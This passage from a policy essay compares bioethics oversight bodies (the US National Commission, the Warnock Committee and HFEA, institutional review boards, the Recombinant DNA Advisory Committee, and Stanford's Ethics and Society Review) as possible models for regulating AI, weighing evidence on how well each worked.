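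One request concerned compensation for injured subjects. The commission wanted the government to study how many people are injured in research and whether the country needs a national system to compensate them. Because earlier calls for such a system had gone unanswered, it also asked for an official reply explaining why the government would change or keep the current arrangements. According to *Recommendations for review boards*, the other request covered the whole list of recommendations and asked the White House science office or another federal body to either present plans for change or defend the status quo.

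The commission was requesting something that Congress had twice required by law. The request changed little, at least on compensation. The revised Common Rule still does not require anyone to pay injured subjects. For studies with more than minimal risk, the consent form only has to say whether any compensation is available.

### Did the duty to respond make a difference?

The table lists the main recommendations, whether anyone had a legal duty to answer them, and what happened.

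| Recommendation | Who had to act | Duty to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for fetal research (1975) | HEW | Yes | Rules after 79 days |
| Rules for research on prisoners (1976) | HEW | Yes | Rules in 1978 |
| Rules for research on children (1977) | HEW, then HHS | Yes | Rules in 1983 |
| Rules for the mentally infirm (1978) | HEW, then HHS | Yes | Proposed, never completed |
| Uniform federal rules (1981) | All research agencies | Yes | Common Rule in 1991 |
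| Definition of death (1981) | State legislatures | No | Most states passed it |
| Compensation for injuries (1982) | HHS | Yes | None |
| Life-sustaining treatment (1983) | Courts and hospitals | No | Wide use |
| Fetal tissue transplants (1988) | HHS | No | Refused in 1989, accepted in 1993 |
| Creation of embryos for research (1994) | President | No | Refused |
| Temporary ban on cloning a child (1997) | Congress | No | No law |
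| Funding to extract stem cells from embryos (1999) | Congress | No | No change in the law |

The duty was not necessary for success, since the two most influential reports of the President's Commission went to authorities that had no such duty. It was not sufficient either, because HHS was bound by it and still let two sets of recommendations drop.

The duty could still have improved a recommendation's chances. Four of the six recommendations that carried it led to federal rules, while the four from 1988 onwards, which did not carry it, were refused or not acted on, at least at first. But those four all concerned abortion or embryos, and two of them needed an act of Congress, which is much harder to get than a regulation. Fetal research is the only subject in the table that combined the duty with a dispute over abortion. It produced the fastest rules of all, but the expiring ban and the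 four-month deadline also created pressure to act quickly.

Two of the National Commission's weaker reports offer a small comparison. The duty to respond covered its guidelines for HEW's health services but not its study of new technology, which came under a different section of the Act. Neither report had any noticeable effect, which suggests that a duty to respond does little for a report nobody wants.

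The participants' recollections do not suggest that the duty mattered much either. When Gray asked former members and staff of the National Commission to explain its successes, none of them mentioned the duty, though he thought they might have taken it for granted. Some of the President's Commission's staff blamed the failure of the compensation report on the lack of such a duty, although their own commission's law contained one. They may have believed that it did not cover a request for a trial scheme. If the commission's own staff did not think the duty applied, agencies probably did not worry much about it.

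According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the President's Commission deliberately made few specific recommendations that agencies would have to answer. Agencies sometimes acted anyway. After the commission published *Splicing Life*, its report on genetic engineering, the NIH committee that oversaw gene-splicing research set up a group to consider the technical and ethical sides of gene therapy.

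The best evidence that the duty worked is the creation of the Ethics Advisory Board. The National Commission recommended a continuing board, and the Office of Technology Assessment says that HEW set one up rather than publish reasons for refusing. But the department was not entirely reluctant, since NIH had discussed the need for such a board as early as 1970. The duty also applied only once, and it did not stop HHS from closing the board in 1980.

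Gray still considered the duty to respond particularly important for the National Commission's regulatory recommendations, and he may be right about its effect on timing. An official who is inclined to agree with a recommendation but is busy is more likely to act if silence breaks the law and the commission still exists to complain. The duty seems to have had little effect on officials who disagreed or did not care.

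A legislature that wants more than a reply from an AI agency could copy the 1974 ban and decide in advance what will happen if the agency does nothing. This is stronger than requiring a reply, but riskier. The Ethics Advisory Board's role in funding IVF research also rested on a default, which kept blocking that research for years after the Board was gone.

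## From the Warnock Committee to a licensing regulator

In the United States, no commission's advice led to a lasting national law permitting embryo research. Britain had much the same dispute in the 1980s and settled it by creating a regulator, the HFEA, which began licensing fertility clinics and embryo research in 1991. The Warnock Committee, which proposed the regulator, was an advisory body with no more legal power than the American commissions. Its success is why people such as Verity Harding, a writer on technology policy, have proposed the committee as a model for AI.

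### The committee of 1982

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. Four years later the British government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider the new techniques and recommend "policies and safeguards". In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock described the committee's terms of reference as very precise and in some ways restricted. The government published the committee's report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

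The members agreed fairly easily to allow IVF but found it harder to agree on research that would destroy embryos. Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* reconstructs their debate over this research from newly released government files. The committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo research. The first paper on the agenda was a count of the letters that the committee, ministers and members of Parliament (MPs) had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The letters gave the members little reason to expect their recommendations to be popular, although people who write to a government inquiry are not a representative sample of the public.

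The committee's civil servants had drawn up eleven questions for the meeting, about which experiments should be "allowed" or "permissible", who should decide, and whether research on an embryo should have to stop by a certain day of its development. According to Franklin, the list did not include the words "ethical" or "moral". The members had already agreed not to debate when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. Like the National Commission, they looked for agreement on what to permit without trying to agree on the reasons.

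Seven of the Warnock Committee's sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed all of it, and four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for experiments. The committee approved creating embryos for research by only nine votes to seven. The published report included the dissents. It recommended setting up a licensing authority with substantial lay membership and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days.

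### The fourteen-day limit

At about fifteen days, a human embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future body's head-to-tail axis. Until roughly then, the embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. The US Ethics Advisory Board had proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979.

Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, did much to explain these stages to the other members. The committee at first used "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. But the papers for the November meeting introduced a narrower term, the "embryo proper", for the small group of cells that becomes the fetus. Most of the other cells form the placenta and membranes. The biology was sound, but Franklin shows that other stages could also have served as a limit. The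 civil servants' list included the start of implantation in the womb, at five or six days, and its end, at eleven or twelve. An official at the Home Office, the interior ministry, had suggested twenty days.

The committee recommended a fourteen-day limit on embryo research instead of a principle, such as a ban once an embryo can feel pain. Scientists would have argued about when an embryo begins to feel pain, and a researcher who could go to prison needs to know on which day an experiment becomes a crime. Warnock later defended the rule by pointing out that everyone can count to fourteen. An inspector can also check compliance from laboratory records without a theory of the embryo's moral status.

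The civil servants warned members that possible limits were "somewhat arbitrary" and that new technology could undermine the reasons for them. Any age limit is arbitrary in one sense, but a law on voting still needs one. The more serious problem is that the reasons for fourteen days support different limits. A limit based on the possibility of twins should stay near fourteen days, while one based on pain could be several weeks later. People who believe an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation would allow no research at all. The committee did not have to choose among these reasons in 1984, but Parliament will find the choice harder to avoid if it reconsiders the limit.

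Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the fourteen-day rule was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that nobody in the 1980s could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days, and that scientists began asking for a longer limit once keeping one alive for fourteen days seemed feasible. The committee's files partly support her. In October 1983 its secretary recorded that Warnock personally had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling probably required a cut-off.

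The rule still had some value. It showed the public that Parliament would set limits. Since 2016, when two teams reported growing embryos for twelve or thirteen days, it has also stopped experiments that scientists want to do. It was probably easier to agree on because it blocked no research that was feasible at the time. An AI law that limited capabilities no model yet had might pass easily for the same reason, but companies would press to change it as their models approached the limit.

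### From report to Act

The report did not persuade Parliament at first. In February 1985, seven months after it appeared, MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research and allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. Opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until it ran out of time.

In 1985, without waiting for legislation, the publicly funded Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, with lay members as well as scientists and doctors. It visited clinics, issued guidelines and reviewed research projects, using Warnock's fourteen-day limit. It could not punish clinics that ignored it, but it gave supporters of research a working example of what they wanted Parliament to put into law, and it gave the future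 regulator some tested procedures.

The government moved slowly, consulting the public again before proposing two alternative clauses in 1987, one banning embryo research and the other permitting it under licence. Parliament would choose between them in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. In April 1990 the House of Commons chose research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

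Many MPs had changed their minds or been replaced since 1985. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the committee. Scientists and patients had campaigned for five years, often using the word "pre-embryo" for the embryo in its first fourteen days, which their opponents considered a way of avoiding the problem by renaming it. Days before the vote, Robert Winston and three colleagues reported the first pregnancies after tests on embryos for inherited disease, which gave MPs a medical benefit to cite. The committee's main contribution was probably a complete scheme that a nervous government could adopt, but without the campaign, Powell's side might well have won.

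### How the HFEA works

Anyone in the UK who creates, keeps or uses an embryo outside the body needs a licence from the HFEA. So does a clinic that stores eggs or sperm or uses donated ones. Each research licence covers one project. Before granting one, an HFEA committee must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the Act and needs human embryos.

Ministers appoint the HFEA's members. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or someone who works with embryos, and such people must make up less than half of the other members. Ruth Deech, who chaired the HFEA in the 1990s, recalled serving with a bishop, a rabbi and an actress (Hansard, 2026).

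Each licensed clinic must have a "Person Responsible", a named individual accountable for everything the clinic does under its licence. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) explains that treatment licences can run for up to five years but usually run for four, because inspectors must visit at least every two years. If a clinic breaks the rules, the HFEA can add conditions to its licence, shorten it, suspend it or take it away.

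The most serious breaches are crimes. Working on embryos without a licence is punishable by up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo beyond fourteen days by up to ten. Prosecutors, not the HFEA, bring these cases.

Parliament kept the most disputed questions for itself, as the table shows.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is embryo research legal, and for how many days? | Parliament, by an Act |
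| May research serve a new purpose, or may doctors use mitochondrial donation? | A minister, by regulations that both Houses must approve |
| May this clinic or laboratory operate, and under what conditions? | An HFEA committee |
| Did someone commit a crime? | The courts |

### Mitochondrial donation

The decision on mitochondrial donation went through most of these stages. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. Doctors can avoid passing on most of the faulty DNA by moving the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilisation. The child then has DNA from three people, though the donor's share is tiny.

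British law prohibited doctors from implanting an embryo altered in this way. In 2008 Parliament kept the prohibition but allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease if both Houses approved. The HFEA then convened scientific panels to review the technique's safety and ran a public consultation. In February 2015 the Commons approved regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.

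Clinics still needed the HFEA's approval after these votes. The HFEA commissioned another scientific review, decided in December 2016 to allow cautious use, and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017. The clinic must also apply for approval for each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children.

The first licence came nine years after the change in the law. Meanwhile, a doctor from New York announced in 2016 that a baby had been born after a similar procedure, which he had carried out in Mexico to avoid American restrictions. The British delay hurt patients with a serious disease in the family, and some women would have become too old for treatment while they waited. But the process let members of Parliament vote on the principle and leave the judgement of safety to specialists.

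The HFEA does not need a new parliamentary vote for each technique, so research can move much faster. In early 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos left over from IVF. Parliament had already made such research legal under licence and banned implanting the embryos afterwards.

### The HFEA's record

The HFEA has lasted 35 years, while the US Ethics Advisory Board lasted about two. The HFEA survived a government plan, announced in 2010, to close it and divide its work among other regulators. Franklin attributes the British system's durability to a bargain in which scientists may do controversial work if they accept very strict supervision. Franklin also reports that more than a dozen countries, including India and China, now apply the fourteen-day limit.

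The best evidence of public trust is that Parliament has repeatedly widened what the law allows. It added stem cell work to the permitted purposes of embryo research in 2001, revised the Act in 2008 and approved mitochondrial donation in 2015. These votes could reflect confidence in the regulator, but an opponent of embryo research could equally say that regulation made each further step look respectable.

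The results for patients are easier to measure. Geeta Nargund, a fertility doctor and member of the HFEA's board, told the Lords that the share of IVF births that produced twins or more had fallen from about 30 per cent in the 1990s to 3 per cent. Multiple births are the biggest health risk of IVF for mothers and babies. But the HFEA says it achieved the fall by working with professional and patient groups, and that it still lacks the power to deal directly with the few clinics where the rate remains high. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25 involved an incident, but that figure does not measure whether the treatments patients paid for worked.

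It is harder to tell whether regulation helped research. British scientists could obtain licences for work that US federal agencies could not fund, with no fear that a new government would ban it by order. Yet the team that first isolated human embryonic stem cells, in 1998, worked in Wisconsin with private money and no regulator like the HFEA. Deech credited the HFEA's caution for the advances that followed the cloned sheep Dolly, but the HFEA did not regulate the cloning of sheep.

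Winston, now a Labour peer, gave the Lords a much less flattering account. He said inspectors called his research laboratory the best they had ever visited, then gave it a terrible review a year later, although he had changed nothing they had praised. He blamed a new set of inspectors, some of them in private practice and, he thought, jealous. His colleague Kate Hardy, one of the four authors of the 1990 paper on embryo testing, gave up embryo research as a result. Winston thinks that the HFEA was important in its time but is no longer fit for purpose, and that IVF should be regulated like other medicine.

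Winston also said that specialists abroad laugh at the HFEA, while Deech said that other countries admire and copy it. Both have personal reasons for their views, and neither offered more than anecdotes. Winston's complaint about inspections is more useful, because a licensing body needs inspectors who understand the work, and in a small field many of those people are competitors of the people they inspect. An AI regulator that borrowed its inspectors from AI companies would have the same problem.

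### The 2023 proposals and the government's response

In November 2023 the HFEA published fifteen proposals for changing the law it works under, which Parliament had revised only once, in 2008. It wanted to inspect good clinics less often and poor ones more, to share patient records with the National Health Service (NHS), and to let donor-conceived children learn the donor's identity from birth instead of at 18. It also wanted more freedom to support innovation, and an Act that could adapt to unforeseen technologies.

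The most important proposal for a designer of regulators is to let the HFEA impose fines, which it cannot do now. Its strongest penalty is to suspend a clinic's licence, but patients may then lose access to treatment halfway through. Because this can hurt the people the HFEA is supposed to protect, it has good reason not to use its main power. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it could only withdraw a model on which hospitals or businesses already depended.

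The fertility business has also outgrown the HFEA's powers. The number of IVF patients grew from about 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023, and patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment. Many clinics belong to commercial groups and sell "add-ons", extra treatments that often have little evidence behind them. The HFEA can rate the evidence for add-ons but cannot stop clinics from offering them.

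Apricity, an online company that arranged treatment at licensed clinics, told its patients a few days before Christmas 2024 that it would close on 1 January. One couple was waiting for an embryo transfer. The HFEA could not step in because Apricity had no licensed premises, and Parliament had assumed in 1990 that any fertility clinic would operate from a physical site.

Ministers have neither rejected nor acted on the proposals. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, complained in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that the government had issued no formal response. In June 2025 ministers said they would decide how to proceed "at the earliest opportunity". In January 2026 they were still "continuing to engage" with the HFEA on its priorities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026).

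On 4 June 2026 Deech opened a debate in the Lords on whether fertility law was still adequate. She asked for a select committee and a draft bill, the route Parliament had taken before the 2008 revision. Most of the speakers who addressed the HFEA's proposals supported at least some of them. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had been Winston's IVF patient, backed stronger powers to protect patients but wanted to keep the fourteen-day limit and separate consent for each research project. Baroness Blake, replying for the government, said the parliamentary session was too full for reform, but that ministers would consider a select committee among other options.

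Deech called the reply disappointing. Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* reported that the government was still "considering a range of proposed reforms" on 1 July. Lack of time is a constraint, but Deech also acknowledged a political risk. Once a government reopens the Act, legislators can attach restrictions that have little to do with the original problem. Putting the main rules in an Act has protected them from hasty changes but has also hindered sensible ones.

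### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from human stem cells, without fertilising an egg. These stem cell-based embryo models could help researchers study miscarriage, infertility and the safety of drugs in pregnancy. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said in a 2024 speech (*HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*) that the Act does not explicitly regulate these models. He called its definition of an embryo vague and "now arguably inadequate".

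The 1990 Act's definition of an embryo had caused trouble before. It referred to fertilisation, which the cloning method used to make Dolly the sheep does not involve, so in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos. Parliament passed an emergency law within weeks to ban implanting them, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. A Commons committee, whose report appears in Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies*, called the attempt to define an embryo "counter-productive". It suggested listing the kinds of embryo that doctors may implant and regulating the others as research material.

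Researchers who make embryo models now follow a voluntary code, published in 2024 by the Cambridge Reproduction research network and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code for now but fears it would not survive a public scandal, for example over a model that could feel pain. A minister or court might then classify the models as embryos, which would subject them to all the Act's restrictions at once. A similar legal interpretation has effectively halted this research in Australia.

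The council wants Parliament to state that the models are not embryos, prohibit anyone from implanting them in a person or animal, and let a regulator try out lighter rules. The ban on implantation is the easiest to justify, since it deals with the most alarming use and would barely restrict current research. A blanket statement that models are not embryos could go out of date if scientists produce one that can develop into a baby. Laws that define an AI model by the amount of computing used to train it have a similar problem, because developers may find ways to reach the same capability with less.

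### A thirty-day limit

After the 2016 experiments, the Nuffield Council held a workshop on the fourteen-day limit and found no clear scientific case for changing it. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, thought Parliament would want a much better case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. By November 2024 the HFEA had concluded that the government should extend the limit to 28 days. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days.

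The extra time would let researchers study the formation of the heart and other organs, and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Each project that went beyond fourteen days would have to justify its own limit, up to a maximum of 30 days, and the HFEA would write that limit into the licence and enforce it. Thompson had described a similar plan for 28 days, in which scientists would keep embryos for the shortest time needed to answer their question. Both plans would keep a clear maximum number of days but give the regulator much more discretion below it.

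The council had consulted a Citizens' Summit of about 110 people, and said participants wanted a clear legal limit, public benefit and strong oversight. Pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026) reported that Right To Life UK, which opposes abortion, called the proposal "macabre and deeply inhumane" and objected that nobody had asked the participants to vote on abandoning the current limit. Smajdor's objection is harder to answer. She says participants relied on scientists for information about future benefits, and that scientists, who stand to gain most from the change, had exaggerated the promise of embryo research before.

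Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, supports the extension because scientists cannot study conditions that arise after day fourteen without observing those days. Her argument is a good reason to expect new knowledge, though not necessarily new treatments. It doesn't answer the bishop, who accepts there may be medical benefits but thinks an embryo's individuality matters more. Only Parliament can change the limit.

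## Approval of individual studies

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) decide whether to approve individual studies of human subjects, much as an HFEA committee does for embryo research in Britain. The National Commission's reports shaped the rules these boards apply. About 2,300 boards were reviewing federally regulated research in April 2021, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

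### How a board reviews a study

A researcher sends the board a protocol (a detailed plan of the study), the consent form and any material subjects will see. The board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not vote on a study if they have a conflict of interest in it.

If a study poses more than minimal risk, a majority of the board must meet to discuss it, and at least one non-scientist must be present. Minimal risk means no more risk than people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. One experienced member can often review a minimal-risk study, and some studies, such as anonymous surveys, need no review.

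The board applies the Belmont principles by checking the study's risks, its choice of subjects and its consent form. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. Researchers must tell the board before they change an approved plan, and the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year.

Boards get their power from federal funding and from drug regulation. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the health department, enforces the Common Rule in research that the department conducts or funds. The FDA has similar rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for the trials. A drug company that takes no federal money still needs a board's approval to test a product it hopes to sell. Research outside both systems may not need a board's approval. GAO gives the example of a privately funded test of a new surgical technique.

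### Evidence on effectiveness

GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well boards protect people. One reason is that nobody has a validated way to measure this. A subject may be harmed for reasons no board could have foreseen, and a study that harms nobody might have been just as safe without review. GAO examined 11 boards, chosen to differ in type and size, and nine collected data on their own performance. Most of this data concerned workload, speed, customer satisfaction or compliance with regulations. Only one board surveyed research subjects about their experience.

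The agencies inspect boards for compliance, but not often. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, and OHRP about seven, less than 1 per cent of the boards it oversees. The FDA put only 4 per cent of its inspections in its most serious category. OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 per cent of its routine inspections.

This difference probably reflects how the agencies inspect. The FDA leaves lesser faults out of its figure, and its inspectors look at no more than three protocols per visit. OHRP sends eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. But OHRP completed only 29 routine inspections in those 12 years, so its figure is not a reliable estimate for boards in general.

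In its warning letters, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Inspectors can check these easily, but they reveal little about whether a board made good decisions. The agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many protocols each handles, and some of those numbers are wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported its combined total for each of them, so it appeared to review eight times as much research as it did.

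OHRP's investigation of a trial in premature babies shows how hard it is to judge a board's decision even after the results are known. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 hospitals assigned babies to a higher or lower level of oxygen, both within the range that paediatricians then accepted. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the consent form approved by the lead hospital's board had left out "reasonably foreseeable risks", including the higher risk of death. It then suspended its action against the hospital while it wrote guidance on what those words meant, which was still unfinished ten years later. Parents should have learned that the oxygen level might affect their baby's survival, but the researchers ran the trial because nobody knew which level was better.

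The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to look for ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. OHRP asked a departmental advisory committee for help, and the committee approved its advice in October 2023 (SACHRP 2023). A University of Pennsylvania page on the problem fairly calls this work "long overdue", since Congress had required the boards almost fifty years earlier. An AI approval body could collect evidence from its first case by recording what it asked developers to change and what later went wrong.

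### Costs, critics and defenders

Delay is the easiest drawback of board review to measure. GAO cites a RAND survey of 263 boards in which studies that needed a full meeting waited an average of about 25 days for approval from government boards and 44 days from university boards. Some boards also pay for voluntary accreditation, which costs between $13,000 and $91,000 initially, plus an annual fee. Federal officials told GAO there was no evidence that accreditation improved reviews.

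Critics think the harm to patients is much larger. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that research seldom harms its subjects, while boards delay or prevent studies that would save lives. Critics often cite a project in Michigan's intensive care units, where infections from catheters fell sharply after staff began using a short checklist. In 2007 OHRP objected that the project was research and had not gone through proper review, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the office changed its position in early 2008.

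Defenders reply that the Tuskegee study shows what researchers did when no outsider had to approve their plans. They can also point out that university boards are slow partly because they try to improve a study's design as well as check its risks. Boards rarely reject a study outright, but that doesn't prove they are useless, because researchers who expect a review may drop their worst ideas before submitting them. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it would justify almost any committee.

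The checklist case is good evidence against reviewing low-risk work as if it were a drug trial, and the 2017 revision of the Common Rule exempted more kinds of study. The case is weaker evidence for abolishing review boards. Nobody has the outcome data to show whether they prevent more harm than they cause.

### Commercial boards

Some boards are independent businesses that review studies for a fee. They made up 2 per cent of the boards in 2021 but reviewed 48 per cent of the drug research in FDA data that year, up from 25 per cent in 2012. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise by slowing research at universities and hospitals. Drug companies were paying for more trials and wanted quick answers. Federal agencies also began to encourage, and later to require, a single board for studies at several sites, which suited firms that had the staff to handle large trials. Two companies owned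 by private equity firms, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 per cent of the independent boards' share in 2021.

Commercial boards can be fast without being careless. They often pay their members and meet several times a week, while university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. But a company that sells reviews has a reason to please its customers. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, investigators sent three independent boards a study of a medical device that did not exist. One board approved it and later closed.

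Senator Warren's office (2023) said that the private equity takeover had "exacerbated" conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might weaken protection, but GAO had no measure of protection to compare the two kinds of board. FDA inspectors put 7 per cent of their inspections of independent boards in the most serious category, compared with 4 per cent overall. The difference is small, and the violations often concerned paperwork.

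Universities have conflicts too, since they receive money for the research that their own boards review. In a 2015 study of university board members, a quarter of those who reported conflicts of interest had voted on research in which they had one. Some commercial boards limit the problem by barring members from owning shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of board meetings. An AI reviewer that depended on developers' fees would need at least these rules, and preferably a system that prevented developers from choosing their reviewer.

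### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

An ordinary board is local and seldom debates a study in public. For gene therapy, NIH added a national committee that did.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and asked NIH to set up a committee to study the risks. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. The committee worked mainly on laboratory safety at first. NIH issued guidelines in 1976, and an institution that accepted NIH money for this kind of research had to follow them or risk losing its funding. Private companies without NIH money could choose whether to comply.

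The committee took up the genetic treatment of patients partly because of *Splicing Life*, the President's Commission's report on genetic engineering. Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations had written to President Carter warning of fundamental dangers from the new technology, and the White House passed their concerns to the commission. In its 1982 report, the commission distinguished changes that a patient's children could inherit from changes to the patient's own body cells, which it thought raised much the same questions as other new treatments. Representative Al Gore held a hearing on the report.

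The committee was already eight years old when *Splicing Life* appeared, although Brian and Cook‐Deegan say that the report became the basis for it. The committee's subgroup on gene therapy came after the report. In 1985 the committee approved the subgroup's "Points to Consider", a list of questions for researchers about risks, alternative treatments, the choice of patients and consent. The commission could not approve or refuse any experiment, but it influenced what the committee, which had that power, asked about.

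A gene therapy proposal went first to the researchers' own review board and a local biosafety committee. The national committee then debated it at an open meeting and sent a recommendation to the NIH director. The FDA reviewed it separately. After these reviews, NIH doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in September 1990, treating a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. Because the debate was public, other researchers could learn what reviewers objected to, and people outside science could hear the arguments before a trial began.

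Researchers and companies complained that the committee duplicated the FDA's work. By the mid-1990s the committee had approved more than a hundred trials, and many new proposals resembled earlier ones. In 1996 Harold Varmus, the NIH director, proposed abolishing the committee. After public objections, NIH kept it but in 1997 ended its role in approving trials. The committee could still select unusual proposals for public discussion, but only the FDA could now stop a trial nationally.

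Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died on 17 September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a liver disorder that diet and drugs mostly kept under control. Four days earlier, doctors had given him a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and the virus set off a massive immune reaction.

The committee approved Gelsinger's trial in 1995, when it still had the power to do so, after some reviewers had raised doubts about the risk to patients in stable health. His death therefore doesn't show that the committee should have kept that power, although it is sometimes taken as proof. The clearest failures came after approval, which is of limited use if reviewers don't hear about harm once the work is under way. FDA investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients and had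 treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. When NIH checked other trials that used the same kind of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 to NIH as its rules required.

NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019, renamed it and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general. By then the FDA had long experience with gene therapy, so a second review of routine trials added little. But the change also ended regular public discussion of unusual trials.

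### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Most AI research falls outside these systems because it studies algorithms rather than people. Even when a project involves human subjects, a board that follows the Common Rule should leave aside what might happen in the long run when people use the findings, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. A board could therefore object if a face recognition project mistreated its volunteers, but not because a government might use the finished system to track dissidents.

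In 2020 four Stanford professors created a review to fill this gap. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein says the idea came from an email about a rejected grant, in which the philosopher Debra Satz wrote that review boards dealt with risks to human subjects and not to human society (Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*). The four professors persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) to withhold grant money until applicants had completed the review.

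*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review process, in which applicants attach a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say what researchers in their field should do about those risks and how their own design does it. The professors added this second part because early applicants had named risks and then argued that these were unlikely.

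HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund, based on their scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, including one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond. It can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

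The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked the teams behind all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. One large-project team planned to build AI tutors that would keep students enrolled longer. The panel pointed out that such a system might learn to neglect the students most likely to drop out, because it could score better by concentrating on the others. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity, test the system with diverse groups and design it for classrooms with a teacher present.

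Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work. It acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of comments, it agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not restrain an employer who bought a similar device.

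Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All of them said they would submit to the review again, although some only if it was required. Fifty-eight per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research. With so few replies, the margin of error puts that figure between 37 and 77 per cent. Follow-up interviews covered 15 projects, and only four interviewees could name a specific change. One of the four had reorganised the whole project around privacy.

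These results are encouraging but weak. The people who ran the review also published the evaluation, though they had outsiders conduct the interviews. They had no record of how applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. Nobody checked whether the finished projects did less harm. The panel's written comments are better evidence. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. Some researchers wanted more help judging which risks were serious, and one engineer found the exchange "a little bit like busy work".

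By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). It had identified a risk of bias in 80 per cent of the projects and of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. One team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal officials and people in industry, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more advice. HAI does not report a new survey of whether projects changed.

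The review has at least lasted. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals with an August 2026 deadline, still required a one-page statement. It offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, and only Stanford faculty could lead a project.

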